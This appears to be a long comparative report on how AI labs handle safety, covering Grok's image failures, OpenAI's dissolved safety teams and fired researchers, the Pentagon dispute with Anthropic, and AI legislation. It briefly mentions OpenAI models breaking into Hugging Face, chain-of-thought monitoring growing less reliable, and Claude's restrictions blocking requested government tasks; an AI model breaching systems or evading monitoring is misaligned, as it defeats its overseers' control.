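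How fast a company fixes a fault depends partly on the kind of fault. A company can reverse a bad prompt or update in hours, as xAI and OpenAI did, but nobody yet knows how to make a chatbot reliable over months of conversation with a suicidal person. Blocking requests to undress people in photographs is much easier, and three competitors already refused them in the Reuters test. xAI's slow and partial repair of its image tools is therefore harder to excuse than OpenAI's delay in protecting vulnerable users, although the harm alleged against OpenAI is worse.

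xAI's three failures had different immediate causes, but in the last two xAI had loosened a product that millions of people used in public and discovered the consequences afterwards. It also marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. That is fairly good evidence of a lasting preference for fewer restrictions, since it affected both text and images and survived two public embarrassments. xAI's safety frameworks of 2025 did not address it, because they dealt with catastrophes and set no limit on this kind of harm.

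### What X explains

X made the harm much larger because users could type a short reply under the victim's own photograph, and Grok would publish the result to everyone reading the thread. Someone using an ordinary undressing tool has to find it and then post the picture somewhere. The 14-fold jump after Musk's posts also had more to do with publicity than with any known change to the model that day.

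Grok's failures were also easier to see because its account posted images publicly on X, where researchers could collect 20,000 of them. ChatGPT conversations are private, and Adam Raine's became public because his parents found them on his phone. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. A count of public scandals would miss almost all of those conversations, including some ChatGPT may have handled badly. Anthropic has no comparable case, but Claude had far fewer consumers and did not edit photographs, so its clean record here is weak evidence of caution.

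In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that non-consensual AI images on the platform go well beyond those Grok makes, and that X blocked his organisation's research into them. This is a complaint about how X moderates posts, and it would remain even if Grok refused every request for such images.

But X does not explain what Grok would generate. People also used the standalone app to create sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, as reported by Indicator. And unlike competition, X is not an outside pressure on xAI, which owned the platform, chose to put the image editor there, and could have withdrawn it on the first day.

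## Safety staff who leave and safety teams that are dissolved: OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts, before launch, about the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and safety staff at Meta objected to romantic chatbots for minors. Outsiders rarely hear of such warnings until someone resigns, sues or leaks a document. OpenAI has had the most public departures of the five labs, and since 2024 it has broken up at least three named safety teams. These events are good evidence that many of its safety staff lost confidence in the company, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats its models, because much of the teams' work moved to other teams and many people left for unrelated reasons.

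### From the founding of Anthropic to May 2024

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said that the group wanted to make safety more central as models grew. OpenAI said at the time that the new venture would probably do more research and less product development. Both accounts may be true. Some of the people at OpenAI who cared most about safety went to a competitor, so part of the later difference between the two labs may come from who works at each.

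In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%.

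Fortune reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic later that month. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, and soon founded his own company.

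More safety staff left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. By August, he said, only about 16 were left. This count comes from one critic and leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products.

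### The terms that kept leavers quiet

Until May 2024, when Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. People who signed could not say that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many employees were worth far more than their salary. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

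Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to act on the threat. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they show that the threat was part of the company's formal terms and not one manager's idea. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

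If someone left OpenAI before late May 2024 and did not criticize it publicly, that is therefore only weak evidence that they had no complaint. Critics have been freer to speak since then, which may explain some of the apparent increase in criticism.

Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted in July 2024. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Companies often make severance pay conditional on such a clause. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they threatened compensation people had already earned.

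### The teams OpenAI broke up after Superalignment

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and said he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI moved his team's work to other departments.

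OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, lasted from September 2024 to early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. The column's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment, but Superalignment did technical research.

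In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during a larger reorganisation. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The aim is reasonable, because a safety team that first sees a model just before release can't change much. Critics replied that a team inside the research organisation is less independent when it wants to delay a launch.

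Three other people with safety or ethics roles left that summer: Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Agarwal's exit may have mattered most for OpenAI's rules, because in 2025 she chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that judges whether a model has reached a threshold and what safeguards it needs.

| Team | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
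| Superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024 | Some staff continued similar projects on other teams; others left |
| AGI Readiness | Dissolved in October 2024 | Other departments |
| Mission Alignment | Dissolved by February 2026 | Seven employees moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Reorganised in July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Senior staff responsible for separate dangers |

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

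OpenAI created the Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, and The Next Web later said it should have asked.

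On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told the publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two sides largely agree on the facts. Different senior people now handle different dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. The two sides disagree about whether people who work in several teams but report to the same executive still count as one team.

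The practical concern is whether anyone still weighs all of a model's dangers together. The Next Web's original article argued that no single team did. OpenAI partly answered this objection by naming one executive who receives all the reports, and its Safety Advisory Group was already judging different dangers together. But Jain became interim head only in July, and her teams report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

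OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams. The preparedness team also had three heads in less than three years. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role the following spring to work on healthcare, and Scandinaro was the third. Such turnover makes it harder for anyone to remember what the company promised and why. One former employee told Obsolete of OpenAI's safety procedures, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

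### The firings and the resignation of October 2026

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited to examine it. Both had also studied chain-of-thought monitoring, the protection that had become less reliable with Astra.

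OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It denied that it was punishing criticism, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not publish details.

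The researchers described three separate cases, partly in posts on X and partly in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had received access for recruitment and had asked the company to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
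- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that senior people knew about the work.

More of OpenAI's case came out later in the month. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts this from a letter by twenty House Democrats. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but the setting also prevents an employer from checking what its staff shared, so OpenAI had some reason to be concerned even if the researchers revealed nothing confidential.

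Outsiders can't yet tell whether the firings were fair. Achiam, who had left by then, took a sensible middle position. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he said OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information justified such a damaging step.

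In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, for an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. Two such disputes in 30 months are some evidence that OpenAI has a recurring problem handling contact between its safety staff and outsiders. At the least, its rules left people unsure what they could share.

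California's SB 53 may not help in such cases, because it protects safety staff when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, not when they message a private research group.

The open letter also contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. Korbak and colleagues wrote that, until they were dismissed, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that 394 employees had signed a petition for slower AI development. But Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would now give METR less access. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's current pause on its most capable models until independent oversight exists.

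David Robinson resigned the same week news of the firings broke, though there is no known connection. He had led the writing of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major models, so he knew the company's promises unusually well. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

Robinson argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" that grow with the models' abilities. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style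 safeguards*).

### Reasons that had nothing to do with model safety

A list of everyone who has left OpenAI would greatly overstate the number of safety protests. The reasons people gave vary widely:

| Person | Job at OpenAI | Left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety |
| John Schulman | Co-founder and alignment lead | August 2024 | To do more hands-on alignment research at Anthropic |
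| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Limits on publishing, among other reasons |
| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of robotics | March 2026 | Too little deliberation over a Pentagon contract |
| Fidji Simo | Head of applications | July 2026 | Health |
| David Robinson | Head of safety transparency | October 2026 | Too little care between launches |

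Schulman said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to alignment research, though he is often counted among the protesters because he worked on safety and went to Anthropic. Kalinowski did object on principle, but NPR (2026) reported that her concern was domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without human authorisation, which is a separate issue from whether OpenAI tests its models properly.

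The exits of summer 2026 are especially hard to interpret because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and replacing much of its management. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left at about the same time as the safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quotes an unnamed source who considered the departures an overdue clearing-out of weak managers, an account that suits the company. But the loss of a head of safety is weaker evidence of a safety problem when heads of sales and operations are leaving too.

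Former employees also have interests. Leike criticised OpenAI shortly before joining a competitor. After Robinson's essay, some readers demanded that people who resign for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That would be useful to know, but a former employee who still holds OpenAI shares stands to lose money if their criticism succeeds, which makes it more credible.

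### Departures and dismissals at the other labs

#### Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment 15 days after he resigned, but his letter gives no basis for connecting the two events.

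Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior staff still at the company publicly endorsed his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

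The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) explained that Coxon had spent three years in pre-training research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He was not on a safety team, and he was warning about the whole industry, so his exit is poor evidence that Anthropic is worse than its rivals. Hubinger's reply is more informative. A lab where a senior researcher can say publicly that the company has no plan is more open than most, but the lack of a plan is a serious problem.

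#### xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position, sued the company in June 2026. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give the leadership a presentation on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that xAI did not immediately respond. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risks.

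Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. If that is right, some of xAI's trouble in 2025 came from one manager, and its conduct should have improved after Ba left in February 2026. But xAI published the Grok 4.20 card weeks late that spring and was late again with Grok 4.5, so Ba cannot be the whole explanation.

#### Meta and Google

Meta has gone further than OpenAI in enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta used her 2017 severance agreement to obtain an emergency order from an arbitrator that barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She still testified before a US Senate subcommittee that April.

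Wynn-Williams did not work on AI safety, and her book is mostly about Facebook's politics and management. But anyone who signed a similar agreement with Meta has seen what can happen to someone who speaks out. The silence of Meta's former safety staff is therefore weaker evidence that they were satisfied than the silence of OpenAI's former safety staff since 2024.

Google's best-known dispute dates from December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, lost her job after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. OpenAI made a similar accusation in 2026. The case is weak evidence about Google DeepMind today, because the team belonged to Google's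 research division and Google did not merge its main AI groups into Google DeepMind until 2023.

### How far departures predict conduct

#### Normal turnover

People change jobs often in this industry, so the number who leave means little without a normal rate to compare it with. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta. These figures cover all staff, not just those who work on safety. SignalFire promotes its employment data to start-ups as a recruitment tool, so it benefits when such rankings attract attention.

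They still give a rough baseline for judging Kokotajlo's count. Keeping 67% of staff over two years means losing about 18% a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in the first eight months of 2024, or about seven if people left twice as fast. Kokotajlo counted 14 departures, which is probably much more than normal turnover, even allowing for errors in both sources.

The 14 decisions to leave were not fully independent, since researchers often follow a leader to a new employer. Kokotajlo, however, said the exits were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

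After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson called himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This is weaker evidence of high turnover than it sounds, because OpenAI has grown very quickly. If a company grows from 500 employees to 5,000 in that time, the original staff will be only a tenth of the total even if nobody leaves.

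#### Whether the work stopped or moved

OpenAI continued alignment research after it dissolved Superalignment. Korbak and Balesni joined the company later and studied how to monitor a model's reasoning, and the tests in Astra's system card were far more extensive than anything OpenAI published in 2023. But the promise of a fixed share of computing power ended with the team, and OpenAI lost two leaders senior enough to insist on it.

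The same distinction applies to the other teams. Seven people who move to other teams can continue their projects, but outsiders can no longer ask who leads the original team or whether it has the resources it was promised. When people leave the company altogether, their departures can change its conduct as well as reveal it, because the lab loses their judgement and those who stay may be more comfortable with the company's direction.

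#### Labs with no team to lose

OpenAI announced its safety teams with names, leaders and ambitious goals, so reporters noticed when each one ended. xAI has no similar list of dissolved teams, but this doesn't show that it took more care, because it had few safety staff to begin with. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. CNN reported in January that three people in safety roles had left xAI in the weeks before Grok's surge of sexualised images. Their departures got less attention than Leike's departure from OpenAI, although they may have removed a larger share of the lab's safety staff.

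Meta broke up its Responsible AI group in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI division. It said the move would bring the work closer to the products, which is much the same explanation that OpenAI gave in 2026.

#### What OpenAI did afterwards

The evidence is mixed on whether waves of departures at OpenAI predict less careful conduct. In the year after the 2024 exits, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, a description OpenAI called unfair. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card and launched the flattering update despite its testers' doubts. But within days of the disputed reorganisation at the end of July 2026, OpenAI slowed down Astra. In the week Robinson resigned, it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

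How OpenAI's managers responded to one warning is better evidence of its safety conduct than the number of people who left. According to the House Democrats, who cite the New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the account is accurate, OpenAI still had staff who noticed and reported the danger, but its leaders prioritized the release schedule.

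## Answers to the same outside demand: the Pentagon, the European code and state law

Labs are easier to compare when an outsider makes the same demand of several of them at about the same time, because each must accept, refuse or negotiate the same terms. California's legislature, the European Commission and the Pentagon each made such a demand between 2024 and 2026. Only Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and it faced consequences for doing so. Meta was the only lab that rejected the European code entirely. The comparison is imperfect because Meta was not one of the Pentagon's main AI contractors, and the labs that answered last had seen what happened to Anthropic.

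### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records from a lawsuit to show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details what followed, based mostly on undisputed facts.

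Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance could be lawful and still do serious harm because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can legally buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals.

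The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. This is a serious argument, since few people would want every software company to be able to veto military operations. But Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the Pentagon could have had its terms without Anthropic's agreement.

#### What the refusal cost Anthropic

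On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labelled a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

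Anthropic told the court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The real losses were probably much smaller, because the forecast was Anthropic's own and the court suspended the measures on 26 March. The refusal also brought good publicity, and Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend. Still, Anthropic kept its limits under a specific threat and a deadline, which is better evidence of principle than a published policy.

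#### What xAI, OpenAI and Google agreed to

xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI made its deal just hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed the agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier contract, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

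The contract wording OpenAI first published supports the critics. It let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose, and barred their use to direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. This limit does little, because the Pentagon can change its own policy. Within days OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, which was a real improvement.

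OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards. That could give it more practical control than Anthropic had, since Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. But Biddle (2026) revealed in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request doesn't prove that OpenAI built such a tool, but it makes the safeguards a less convincing substitute for firm contract terms.

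Google amended its contract on 27 April to let the Pentagon use Gemini in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". According to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but the deal gave Google no power to veto a use.

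Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal, according to Fortune (2026). A similar protest in 2018 led Google to give up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but this time management went ahead. However, Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, following an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It was apparently willing to sell the military a general-purpose model with few enforceable limits, but not to build the drone swarms itself.

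On 31 August the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). This was the platform for which the Pentagon had first asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She also noted that, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, a senior Pentagon official had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here".

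On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because its built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

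The appeals court also decided that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree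 to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands. Lin ruled against the wider measures, which covered other federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

#### Claude in military operations

Anthropic's two limits still allowed Claude to be used in war, and its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

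His reply is consistent with Anthropic's promise, but it also shows how little that promise covered. If an AI system wrongly suggests a target and an officer approves it, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons does not apply. Anthropic also can't check whether the Pentagon respects either limit. Its refusal in February is good evidence that it will give up money to keep a stated rule, but not that the rule prevents much harm.

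### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European code of July 2025 has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted all three that month.

Google signed the European code but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, for example by departing from existing copyright law or exposing trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Those rules ask companies to respect websites' instructions not to collect their content and to reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected work. xAI later sued to block California's law on disclosing training data, so it has resisted rules about its data on both continents while accepting rules about catastrophes, at least on paper.

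Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. His objection had some merit, because the code spells out some duties, such as outside evaluation of the riskiest models, that the Act states only in general terms. But Meta's competitors faced the same uncertainty and signed, and Meta could have accepted the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later. Meta's business may explain part of the difference, because a company that publishes its model weights has more trouble meeting any duty to monitor a model after release.

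Whether a lab signed the European code is a weak guide to its later conduct. xAI signed the safety chapter and was then late with several safety documents. Meta did not sign any part of the code, but in April 2026 it added loss of control, one of the code's four areas of risk, to its own framework.

### State and federal law

#### SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

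OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Meta warned that the bill would discourage open models by making developers answer for what other people did with altered copies. Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered xAI.

Anthropic's support for the bill was more cautious than its reputation suggests, and less clear than Musk's. It first asked for amendments, including one limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After legislators adopted many of them, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not formally endorse it.

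#### SB 53 and OpenAI's change of position

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before it became law. OpenAI lobbied against it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI warned that new companies often couldn't afford to comply. It also proposed that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement, both of which OpenAI had signed.

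OpenAI's campaign also included a subpoena to Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, for private communications about the bill. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its legal fight with Musk and that it wanted to know whether he was funding its critics. That might justify asking about Encode's donors, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI requested messages about the bill.

Google left much of the public argument to trade groups, some of which opposed SB 53, and xAI took no prominent position. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it, but that summer it had started funding political groups to support candidates who favoured lighter state AI rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a separate group with similar aims. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

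On 21 August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to tighten cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would address the kind of breach that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around large companies, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large companies, so his objection is weaker than it would be if California extended them to smaller developers.

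A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI had already started paying for much of the monitoring it wanted the law to require. The proposal would therefore cost OpenAI little and force its large competitors to catch up. It could still be good policy, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would support a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals.

#### The proposals of 2026

The labs now disagree mainly about whether a government should be able to stop a release. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the published proposals of four of the five labs:

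- Anthropic wants a new agency that can test frontier models and block any that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It also wants someone other than the lab to choose its assessors, by random assignment.
- OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre but has not said whether the centre should be able to halt a release. It wants every state to require independent audits, public safety frameworks and incident reports.
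- Google wants an industry-funded body under government supervision. Developers would certify their own models to it before a major release, and audits would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process.
- Meta opposes review before release and says that even a month's delay could cost the United States its lead. It would instead lend the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

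OpenAI has since gone further than its written agenda. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require labs to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Musk, whose company Pielemeier and colleagues did not cover, proposed that leading American and Chinese labs test one another's models before release.

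#### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which was weaker than the company's public proposal. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates said the main bill already before Congress was stronger.

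The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had publicly opposed this unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Anthropic may have thought that only a modest bill could pass. Even so, the text a company gives lawmakers in private is better evidence of what it would settle for than its public essays are. The leak weakens Anthropic's claim to want a regulator with real power over releases, though less than opposing all regulation would have.

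### The industry's own standards body

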